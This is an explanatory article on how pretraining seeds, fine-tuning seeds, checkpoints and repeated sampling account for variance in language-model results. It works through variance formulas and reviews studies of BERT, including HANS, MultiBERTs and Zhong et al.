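# Fine-tuning seeds, checkpoints and repeated sampling as substitutes for rerunning large-model training

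## What rerunning a training run would show, and what can be varied more cheaply

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, the weights start at random values, and the training program changes them slightly at each step so that the network gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a manner of answering. During training, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular steps.

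Chance affects both the training and the use of a model. Before pretraining, a computer sets the starting weights at random and shuffles the text, and a number called the pretraining seed determines the outcome of both. A fine-tuning seed does the same for the order of the fine-tuning data and any new weights the task requires. When someone uses the finished model, it assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software usually picks among them at random, so the same question can get different answers. Asking a fixed model the same question many times is called repeated sampling.

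Pretraining again with the same recipe and a new seed would produce a different model. The run-to-run spread is how much a measured behaviour differs between such models. Almost nobody measures it for large models, because of the cost. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT, a Google language model that is tiny by current standards, 25 times. Each pretraining run took about 1,728 TPU-hours (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). The fine-tuning experiments for each run took about 208 GPU-hours plus 8 TPU-hours, including a search over learning rates and five repeats of every task. GPU-hours and TPU-hours are not interchangeable, so there is no exact ratio, but a single fine-tuning run clearly used a very small fraction of the compute of a pretraining run, and repeated sampling needs no training.

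Researchers still tend to train large models only once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for its main experiments because of compute limits, and three seeds for only one configuration, a three-billion-parameter model. Researchers are therefore interested in proxies, which are sources of variation that stand in for repeated pretraining and take less compute: several fine-tuning seeds on one base model, several checkpoints of one run, or many samples from one finished model.

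### One model and the recipe that made it

Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about an artifact, the particular model tested, from claims about the procedure that produced it. The claim that a model associates nurses with women is about the artifact, while the claim that pretraining on a particular text in a particular way produces such models is about the procedure. One model is a single example of what that procedure produces.

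They imagine a researcher who measures a gender bias of 0.35 in one BERT model and reduces it to 0.25 with a corrective treatment. To reduce it further, the researcher pretrains a new model with the treatment in place from the start, and measures 0.30. The new model also has a different pretraining seed. If changing the seed alone can move the score by 0.05 or more, the researcher can't conclude from the higher score that the more thorough treatment worked less well.

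Reruns matter when a researcher compares two training recipes or wants to know whether the next model from the same recipe will behave like the last one. Someone deciding whether to deploy a finished model doesn't need them, because the decision depends on how that particular model behaves.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, an effect that fades quickly as training goes on. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the two things the pretraining seed controls, the starting weights and the data order, using models of 300 million parameters and five runs for each condition. The final loss, a measure of error in predicting text, had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only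 the order changed. If the variances from the two sources added up, changing both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Apparently changing either one is enough to make runs diverge, and changing the other as well adds little variation.

Those differences in loss are small, but runs that look alike on one measurement can differ considerably on another. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models of 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) with eight seeds. Their benchmark accuracies varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same and only the starting weights changed. But their text prediction on Wikipedia was relatively stable, as were their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings.

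### Underspecification and stress tests

This situation is usually called underspecification, the name D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Trained models are ordinarily checked on a held-out test, which uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. A training recipe is underspecified when it could produce many different models that do about equally well on that test. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which of these models it produces. This matters because the models often behave differently outside the test.

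Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard textbook model, infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only that difference. If it is 0.3 per day, the counts fit both a disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 day and one with β = 0.4 and D = 10 days. The early curves are practically identical, but without countermeasures the shorter infection peaks with about 3 percent of the population ill at once and the longer one with about 40 percent. A fitting program returns one answer or the other depending on where its search starts.

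Rerunning also separates two explanations of failure that look the same in a single run. Some models fail in use because the training data reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Ink did predict cancer in the training images, so every rerun should learn to rely on it. If the cause is underspecification, the reruns fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

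To expose such differences researchers use stress tests, evaluations built to reveal what held-out tests leave hidden. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types:

- Stratified tests compare performance across subgroups of the data, such as patients with different skin types.
- Shifted tests use out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the training data, such as photographs with simulated snow.
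- Contrastive tests change one detail of an input, say the gender of a pronoun, and check whether the output changes when it should not.

They retrain a model several times with small changes, often only a new seed, confirm that the copies score alike on the held-out test, and then stress-test them all. They call the result a conservative indicator because a few retrainings cover only some of the models the recipe could produce. If the copies disagree, that is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is much weaker evidence against it.

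### Splitting the variance

The relation between reruns and their substitutes can be written down exactly. Suppose somebody scores a model on a fixed list of questions. Let Y be the score, S the pretraining seed, T the fine-tuning seed and U the random word choices made in one pass through the list. Each fine-tuned model descends from one pretrained model and each set of answers comes from one fine-tuned model, so the sources of chance sit inside one another, and the variance of the score splits into three variance components:

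$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_T(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S,T])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{S,T}\big[\mathrm{Var}_U(Y \mid S,T)\big]$$

In words, total variance equals the variance over pretraining seeds of the mean behaviour, plus the average variance over fine-tuning seeds, plus the average variance over samples. For the pretraining component, one averages everything that descends from each pretraining run into one number and asks how much those numbers differ. (The choice of test questions is a further source of chance, which the formula leaves out by holding the list fixed.)

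Suppose a model's score is a percentage, and its variance has a pretraining component of 36, a fine-tuning component of 9 and a sampling component of 4. The total variance is 49, so scores from complete reruns have a standard deviation of 7 points. A laboratory that only resamples one finished model would measure a standard deviation of 2 points. If it also repeated the fine-tuning, it would measure √13, or about 3.6 points, roughly half the figure for complete reruns.

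Now suppose the recipe scores 56 on average across pretraining runs, but the only run that exists averages 62. The laboratory fine-tunes that pretrained model a hundred times, samples each result once, and reports 62 with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.7. That result is correct for this pretrained model but six points too high as an estimate of the recipe's average, and a thousand more fine-tunings would only narrow the margin around 62.

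The laboratory also could not detect the problem in its own data, because all hundred scores contain the same extra six points. The scores would look the same if the pretraining component were zero and the recipe averaged 62, or if the component were 400 and this run were moderately lucky. The laboratory cannot estimate that component from one pretraining run, however many fine-tunings or samples it adds. One run also gives only partial information about the other two components, because the formula averages them over pretraining seeds, and a different pretrained model might be far more sensitive to its fine-tuning seed.

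Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, worked out the general rule. If k scores each have variance V and an average correlation ρ with one another, their mean has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

Fine-tunings of one base model are correlated because they share that base, so extra repeats shrink only the V/k part of the variance of the mean. In the invented example, V is 49 and ρ is 36/49, so extra repeats lower the variance from 49 towards 36 but never below it. Four complete reruns, each fine-tuned and sampled once, would lower it to about 12.

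Bouthillier and colleagues measured the same limit when they fixed a different ingredient, the training settings that researchers tune once and then reuse. When only the starting weights varied, averages over as many as 100 runs were at best about as reliable as averages over two fully independent repeats. Varying every source of chance other than the settings raised this to the equivalent of between two and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. This approach carries over only partly to large models, where pretraining is too expensive to vary.

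Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, and weighs one male brain and one female brain five times each. That makes ten readings but only one animal of each sex, and no analysis can fix that. JCGM (2008), the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, applies the same rule to claims about a material. Repeated readings of one specimen are not independent repeats, and the analyst has to add an uncertainty component for differences between specimens.

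How much this matters depends on the size of the pretraining component, and the invented share of 36 in 49 is plausible. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) attributes 73.6 percent of the variance in its outcome to the pretraining seed in one design and 89.9 percent in another. The share could be much smaller for other behaviours and other models.

### Where checkpoints fit

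Checkpoints have no term of their own in the formula. They are successive states of one run, each trained from the one before. A checkpoint's score reflects how far training has progressed, the persistent effects peculiar to that run, and some short-term fluctuation. Comparing checkpoints within a run cancels whatever they all share, including any lasting difference between that run and other runs of the same setup, which is what a rerun would reveal.

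*Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports that checkpoints from a single training run of an image classifier made largely similar predictions, while networks trained from different starting weights differed much more. The early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues describe is consistent with this result, since late checkpoints of one run share the same early phase.

Looking at checkpoints is still reasonable. If a score changes a lot whenever the weights change slightly, perhaps because the test is short or many of the answers are close to a coin toss, it will probably vary between runs too. Variation across checkpoints may well track the run-to-run spread on some measurements, but only actual reruns can establish how closely.

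### Three things to ask of a proxy

Whether a proxy works depends on what somebody wants from it, and people tend to run three different wishes together.

One thing reruns would show is the size of the spread. A researcher who finds recipe A two points ahead of recipe B needs to know whether reruns typically differ by half a point or by five. The formula helps a little here. The fine-tuning and sampling components are parts of the total, so on average the total is at least as large as their sum (13 out of 49 in the example). They don't give a lower or upper bound on the pretraining component.

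To show which measurements are noisier, a proxy only has to rank them in the right order. Suppose three tests have standard deviations of 1, 3 and 6 points across training runs, but a third of a point, 1 and 2 points across checkpoints of one run. The checkpoints rank the tests correctly, so they could be used to choose a stable test, but error bars based on them would be three times too narrow. A constant factor of three would be easy to correct, but finding it requires reruns.

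Noise varies a lot between measurements of the same models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reason in Greek. All three reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. In the three pretraining seeds of *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, preliminary training on artificial symbol sequences raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a grammar test differed in sign between seeds, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9.

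The remaining goal, often the most important for safety, is to learn which behaviours another run could show. A standard deviation is a poor guide to this. Suppose nine runs in ten give a harmful answer 2 percent of the time and the tenth gives it 42 percent of the time. The average is 6 percent and the run-to-run standard deviation is 12 points, but nine runs are 4 points from the average and the tenth is 36 points from it. Repeatedly fine-tuning one of the nine ordinary models might never produce anything like the tenth. A proxy could even have the same standard deviation, because its results vary widely for other reasons, and still miss the behaviour. If one fine-tuning run does produce an unusual behaviour, that shows the base model can be fine-tuned into it, but not how often new pretraining runs would have it.

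### How precise reruns are

Actual reruns answer the right question, but a few of them answer it roughly. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from n independent runs is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

JCGM gives the relative uncertainty of an estimated standard deviation as 52 percent with three runs, 36 percent with five and 24 percent with ten. Reducing it to 10 percent takes fifty runs. The error is also asymmetric. With three runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

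The loss spreads of 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 in *Pre-training under infinite compute* rest on five runs each, so their order means little, and they only suggest that the effects of the two halves of the seed are not additive. Having so few runs also makes it harder to test a proxy. If three reruns have a standard deviation of 4 points and the checkpoints of one run have a standard deviation of 2, the proxy may be about right, too small by half, or too small by a factor of ten.

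Rare behaviours are even harder to observe. A behaviour that occurs in one pretraining run out of ten has a 27 percent chance of appearing at least once in three reruns, and a 65 percent chance in ten reruns.

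## One hundred fine-tunings of a single BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT weights 100 times on the same task. Only the fine-tuning seed differed between runs. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small new layer that turns BERT's internal output into an answer.

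The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. In one pair, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him".

A model could get that pair right without understanding it, by checking only that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. HANS, a stress test that McCoy and Linzen had published with Ellie Pavlick, includes pairs on which shortcuts like this one fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on word overlap will answer that it does, because the two sentences contain the same words.

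### Where the copies differed

All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on 9,815 ordinary MNLI pairs that they had not seen in training. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of the pairs. Two models of that accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated would agree on about 72 percent. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

On HANS sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, with a mean of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 17 points. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, since HANS accepts only two answers, "follows" and "does not follow".

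HANS tests three shortcuts. The first is word overlap. The subsequence shortcut accepts any unbroken stretch of the first sentence, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply "The actor danced". The constituent shortcut accepts any complete grammatical unit, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to imply that the artist slept. For each shortcut, HANS has one category of pairs where it gives the right answer and one where it gives the wrong answer. Here are the accuracies of the 100 copies, in percent:

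| Shortcut | Answer it gives | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence | right | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent | right | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Word overlap | wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Most of the spread is in one category of the six. The other five leave less room for it, because nearly all copies do very well or very badly on them. Averaging hides some variation too. Each category combines five sentence types, and on one type in the last row accuracy ranged from 14 to 70 percent. (An example is "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not imply that the senators ran.)

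### The best of many seeds

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned a larger version of BERT 2,100 times across four tasks and found that the best score was still rising at the largest number of seeds they tried. On RTE, a small inference task, the best of 625 runs scored 77.3 percent, while two earlier papers had reported about 70 percent for the same model. On a paraphrase task, the best BERT run beat the published scores of three newer models. Some of this gain is probably luck with the test questions. RTE has only 277, and picking the best of 625 runs favours those that happen to suit them.

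The same effect applies to McCoy's figures, because a range also widens with more runs. For normally distributed scores, the gap between the lowest and highest averages about five standard deviations with 100 runs but only 1.7 with three. With a standard deviation of 17 points, three runs would typically show a gap of about 29 points on the subject-object swaps, less than half the 66 that McCoy and colleagues found.

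Dodge and colleagues also separated the two things a fine-tuning seed controls, by combining 25 sets of starting weights for the classifier with 25 data orders. The standard deviation across all RTE runs was 6.9 points. It was 6.6 with the starting weights fixed and 6.7 with the data order fixed. Similarly, changing either half of the pretraining seed alone produced nearly the full spread. The classifier's starting weights make up only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

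Much of the spread on RTE came from failed runs, which did about as well as always giving the most common answer. A developer would notice such a failure on the ordinary test and discard the run. McCoy's copies all passed the ordinary test, so their MNLI scores would have given a developer no reason to look further.

### Separate valleys

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can end in many different solutions that fit the MNLI examples equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* and found evidence for this.

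Picture every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the model's loss there as the altitude. Training moves downhill until it settles somewhere low. To see whether two finished models A and B lie in the same valley, Juneja and colleagues blended their weights in different proportions,

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

and measured the loss L of each blend on ordinary MNLI pairs. If there is a ridge between the two models, some blends do worse than the models at either end. Its height is

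$$\max_{\alpha}\big[\,L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\,\big]$$

They first compared the five models that did best on the pairs where word overlap misleads with the five that did worst. Ridges were low within each group of five and high between the two groups. They then measured every pair of models with a refined version of this quantity, the highest ridge on any stretch of the line. A clustering program given only those measurements, not the HANS results, split the 100 models into groups of 88 and 12.

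The 12 models averaged 9.6 percent accuracy on the misleading word-overlap pairs and the 88 averaged 30.1 percent, though their MNLI accuracies were close, at 83.9 and 84.4 percent. Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as the one that generalizes, but this is true only relative to the 12, since 30 percent is still worse than guessing. The 88 tended to use shortcuts based on grammatical units, while the 12 treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

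The valleys explain only part of the spread. The standard deviation was 3.3 points within the small group and 11.0 within the large one, so group membership accounts for about 29 percent of the variance. Most of the rest is variation among the 88 models in the large group.

Longer training would probably not have moved the 12 out of their valley. Juneja and colleagues found a similar split among 100 models fine-tuned on a paraphrase task, and they followed the models during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those well inside the smaller group moved further into it.

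The split depends on both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning method. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, formed no clear groups and did much better on the word-overlap pairs. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier alone before training the whole network, the groups largely disappeared, although the HANS scores changed only slightly.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network McCoy's models diverge. They attached the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another, using the ten best and the ten worst copies on the word-overlap pairs. When they joined a good copy to a bad one, MNLI accuracy barely fell if the join came early, but it fell substantially once more than three quarters of the layers came from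 the copy supplying the early layers. So the early layers, which every copy inherited from the same pretraining run, were still nearly interchangeable after fine-tuning.

### What a wide or narrow spread proves

If fine-tuning seeds alone produce very different behaviour, the recipe doesn't determine that behaviour. Anyone who repeated the whole recipe would draw a new fine-tuning seed as well as a new pretraining seed, so reruns can differ in the ways McCoy and colleagues saw. Two copies with the same MNLI score and very different HANS scores are enough to show this, but not to show how large the total spread across reruns is.

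A narrow spread across fine-tunings doesn't show that results would vary little if the pretraining were repeated. For example, HANS includes passive sentences such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", which does not imply that the student stopped the doctor. All 100 copies scored between 0 and 4 percent on these. Perhaps every BERT pretrained and fine-tuned this way would fail on passives, or perhaps this pretrained BERT has a weakness that affects all its fine-tuned copies, and another would do better. More fine-tunings of the same weights could not distinguish the two. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation, but they had only one pretrained model. Sellam and colleagues later made it possible to check with their 25 pretrained BERTs.

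Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found evidence that fine-tuned models inherit behaviour in this way. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Changing the seed sometimes moved an individual bias from near zero to clearly present. But models that shared a pretrained base had more similar overall patterns of bias than models that shared fine-tuning data.

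The grouping was fairly weak. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means none, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment can't show how much two pretraining seeds of one recipe would differ. It does show that a trait can come from the base model and survive a change of fine-tuning data. Varying only the fine-tuning seed is unlikely to reveal that such a trait could have been different.

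### Larger models

Fine-tuning seeds of much larger models can still differ as much as they did on HANS, but only on some measurements. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) came closest to repeating the HANS experiment at scale in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They fine-tuned seven sizes of OPT, a family of publicly available language models, ten times each, using 16 inference examples per run. The largest model they could fit on their hardware had 30 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the word-overlap part of HANS, but results still varied widely between runs. However, the seed also determined which 16 examples the model saw, so some of this variation may come from the choice of examples, which McCoy and colleagues had kept fixed.

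A closer parallel is in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which reports three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model on Greek reasoning. Their average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change the researchers tested. One part of the benchmark asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, much as MNLI does. Changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of statement stayed about the same. The 67-point drop is as large as the whole range across the 100 BERTs on subject-object swaps, but here the ordinary score fell too, which made the problem easier to notice.

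Safety measurements also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless instructions with five seeds each, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned version complied more often than the original model. In the most extreme case, the Llama model's compliance ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds, though random word choice contributed to that gap. A researcher who ran each recipe only once could easily mistake a difference of this size for the effect of a safety measure.

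Poor training data can make the outcome even less predictable. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes three fine-tunings of Llama-2 on a classification task with 40 percent of the training labels wrong. One run was unharmed, another lost 11 percent and the third collapsed.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code by rewarding successful programs, found much less variation. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of success rates was below half a point at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points for its own reward-based training. With that much variation, demonstrating a 5-point improvement would take 16 seeds for each method. The spread can also depend heavily on the setup within a single study. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*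 (2026) used three seeds for each combination of three base models and five training methods, and the typical standard deviation of a political-agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076.

Such small sets of runs can be misleading. In *AQLoRA* (2026), the variance of one fine-tuning method across three seeds was 71 times that of another. Adding a fourth seed reduced the ratio to 1.9, and with six seeds it was 1.2. Using the same seed also doesn't guarantee the same model. Three runs with the same seed varied about as much as six runs with different seeds, because the order of some calculations on the hardware was not fixed.

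Most of these newer studies used only three to five seeds, too few to rule out a minority like the 12 word-overlap models among McCoy's 100. Three fine-tunings of that BERT would have had a 32 percent chance of including at least one of those 12, and five would have had a 47 percent chance.

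## BERT trained with many pretraining seeds and many fine-tuning seeds

Measuring the variation that changing only the fine-tuning seed doesn't reveal requires pretraining the same model several times and fine-tuning each copy several times. BERT is small enough to do this, and three research groups did so in 2020 and 2021. They could compare the spread among fine-tunings of one pretrained model, which is all that McCoy and colleagues could measure, with the spread among models pretrained separately using the same recipe.

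In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of BERT, from BERT-Mini with 4 layers to BERT-Large with 24, using 10 seeds for each size. They fine-tuned each of the 50 resulting models five times on each of three tasks: MNLI, the inference task that McCoy and colleagues used; QQP, which involves spotting duplicate questions on Quora; and SST-2, which involves judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Pretraining took about 3,840 hours on TPU hardware and the 750 fine-tunings took about 1,200, so the average pretraining run took about 48 times as long as the average fine-tuning. To save compute, they pretrained on shorter passages than Google had used, and their two largest sizes scored two to three points below Google's released models on MNLI.

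Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether a larger model is better on every question or only on average. When they compared one BERT-Large with one BERT-Base, the next size down, the larger model did worse on 4.5 percent of MNLI questions and better on 7 percent. But two fine-tunings of the same BERT-Base differed on about 8 percent, so comparing one model of each size couldn't give them an answer. They had to work out how much of the variation on each question came from the pretraining seed and how much from the fine-tuning seed.

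### Variance on a single question

Let c be 1 if a model answers a particular question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let P and F be the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Zhong and colleagues define two variances for each question:

$$\mathrm{PretVar} = \mathrm{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}_F[c]\big), \qquad \mathrm{FineVar} = \mathbb{E}_P\big(\mathrm{Var}_F[c]\big)$$

These are the pretraining and fine-tuning components of the general variance formula, applied to one question at a time. There is no sampling component because a fine-tuned BERT classifier always gives the same answer to the same question.

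Suppose half of all fine-tuned models get some question right. If half the pretrained models get it right after every fine-tuning and the other half never do, PretVar is 0.25 and FineVar is 0, so fine-tuning one pretrained model a hundred times would show no variation. If instead every pretrained model gets it right after half of its fine-tunings, PretVar is 0 and FineVar is 0.25, and a hundred fine-tunings of any one model would show all the variation.

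The table gives averages over all MNLI questions. The last two columns give the percentage of questions on which two models differed, for pairs fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and for pairs with different pretraining seeds. The pretraining share is PretVar divided by the sum of the two variances.

| Size | PretVar | FineVar | Pretraining share | Differ, same pretraining seed | Differ, different pretraining seeds |
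|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.017 | 0.036 | 32% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 0.017 | 0.036 | 32% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 0.014 | 0.040 | 26% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 0.010 | 0.043 | 19% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 0.007 | 0.043 | 14% | 8.6% | 10.1% |

The disagreement rates are twice the variances. If a fraction p of models get a question right, two models picked at random will split on it, one right and one wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p), while the variance of c is p(1 − p). The same holds among models that share a pretrained base. Writing D for the rate at which pairs differ,

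$$D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{FineVar}, \qquad D_{\text{different}} = 2\,(\mathrm{PretVar} + \mathrm{FineVar})$$

$$\text{pretraining share} = \frac{D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{different}}}$$

For BERT-Large, the rates calculated from the variances are 8.6 and 10.0 percent, and the measured rates are 8.6 and 10.1 percent. The match is equally close for the other model sizes. Readers can therefore calculate the pretraining share from published agreement rates for both kinds of pair.

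These results support using repeated fine-tuning as a proxy for complete reruns. Repeatedly fine-tuning a single pretrained BERT-Large changes 8.6 percent of answers, only 1.5 points less than complete reruns do. Even for BERT-Mini, the gap is only 3.5 points.

The total variance hardly changes with size, but more of it comes from fine-tuning in the larger models. Pretraining variance could fall partly because accuracy rises, since a model that is always right can't vary. Zhong and colleagues checked this by comparing model sizes on questions they answered equally well on average, and BERT-Large still had less pretraining variance than BERT-Base. Among the smaller sizes, the order of pretraining variance changed from task to task. Across all three tasks and two ways of scoring errors, fine-tuning variance was two to eight times pretraining variance, so pretraining accounted for 11 to 33 percent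 of the two combined. It would be rash to extend the trend to current language models, which are thousands of times larger and are fine-tuned quite differently.

### Why the simple estimate is too high

The fine-tuning component is easy to estimate by computing the variance among the five fine-tunings of each pretrained model and averaging the results. The pretraining component is harder to estimate. The variance of the ten models' averages includes some fine-tuning noise, because each average covers only five fine-tunings.

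Consider again the question that every pretrained model gets right after half of its fine-tunings. The true pretraining variance is zero. Yet one model may happen to get it right four times out of five and another only once, and the difference looks like an effect of pretraining. Errors of this kind don't cancel over many questions, because a variance computed this way can't be negative. With k fine-tunings per pretrained model, the simple estimate comes out on average at

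$$\mathrm{PretVar} + \frac{\mathrm{FineVar}}{k}$$

Zhong and colleagues estimate the second term from the spread among fine-tunings and subtract it. For BERT-Large, the simple method without this correction would give about 0.007 + 0.043/5, or 0.016, which is more than twice the corrected figure, and the pretraining share would appear to be 27 percent instead of 14. They also show how to extend the correction to further levels of randomness, such as variation among checkpoints saved late in fine-tuning, though their main analysis leaves that level out.

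With one fine-tuning run per pretrained model, k is 1 and the simple estimate includes the whole fine-tuning component. For example, the spread across three pretrained models, each fine-tuned once, measures the total variation from pretraining and fine-tuning. Somebody planning a complete rerun needs that total, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

### Fifty models that counted as ten

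The same experiment contains a case of pseudoreplication. To count the questions on which small models are truly better, Zhong and colleagues compared how often the 50 BERT-Mini models and the 50 BERT-Large models answered each question correctly. To estimate how many of BERT-Mini's apparent wins were luck, they shuffled the pretrained models into two mixed groups, each with five small and five large models, so that any difference between the groups had to be chance. They then subtracted the rate of chance wins from the rate of observed wins.

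Treating all 50 models of each size as independent, they concluded that BERT-Mini was better than BERT-Large on at least 6 percent of MNLI questions. But fine-tunings of the same base are not independent. When they merged the five fine-tunings of each base into one set of predictions, leaving ten independent units per size, the lower bound fell to about 4 percent. That is still a lot, since BERT-Large's overall accuracy was 10 points higher. They checked some of these questions by hand and found that more than usual had wrong or debatable official answers, but many had correct ones.

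Zhong and colleagues use an invented example to explain why the independence assumption can fail badly. One pretraining run in ten produces a small model that always gets a certain question right, and the other nine produce models that never do. Every large model gets it right in a fifth of its fine-tuning runs. The large model is better on average, at 20 percent against 10. But with only two pretrained small models, there is a one in a hundred chance that both always get the question right, and the small model will then appear perfect on it regardless of the number of fine-tuning runs. Zhong and colleagues thought such extremes unlikely in their own data, where pretraining variance was small.

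### The same comparison with 25 BERTs

Sellam and colleagues pretrained only one size, BERT-Base, but did it 25 times, and fine-tuned each model five times per task. They published the agreement between pairs of models, from which the pretraining share follows. (With more than two possible answers, the rate of disagreement is the sum of the variances for each answer, so the share works out in the same way.)

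| Task | Agree, same pretraining seed | Agree, different pretraining seeds | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shortcut gives wrong answer | 88.3% | 81.9% | 35% |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 97.1% | 95.6% | 34% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 95.0% | 93.2% | 26% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 91.5% | 89.7% | 17% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 15% |
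| MRPC (paraphrases) | 91.7% | 90.4% | 14% |
| RTE (small inference task) | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |

The HANS row confirms the conjecture by McCoy and colleagues that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. On HANS, whose questions are built to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap, two fine-tunings of the same BERT disagreed 11.7 percent of the time, while two fine-tunings of BERTs pretrained with different seeds disagreed 18.1 percent of the time. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses about 35 percent of the disagreement between complete reruns.

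Sellam and colleagues emphasise that changing the pretraining seed reduces agreement more on the stress test HANS than on ordinary tests. The drop is 6.4 points on HANS and 3.5 on MNLI. But HANS answers also vary more between fine-tunings, so disagreement grows by the same proportion on both. Multiplying the disagreement between fine-tunings by about 1.55 would give the right figure for either test, although nobody could have known that factor without pretraining several models.

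RTE is at the other extreme. Fine-tuning on it is so unstable that changing the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed adds little to the variation in results.

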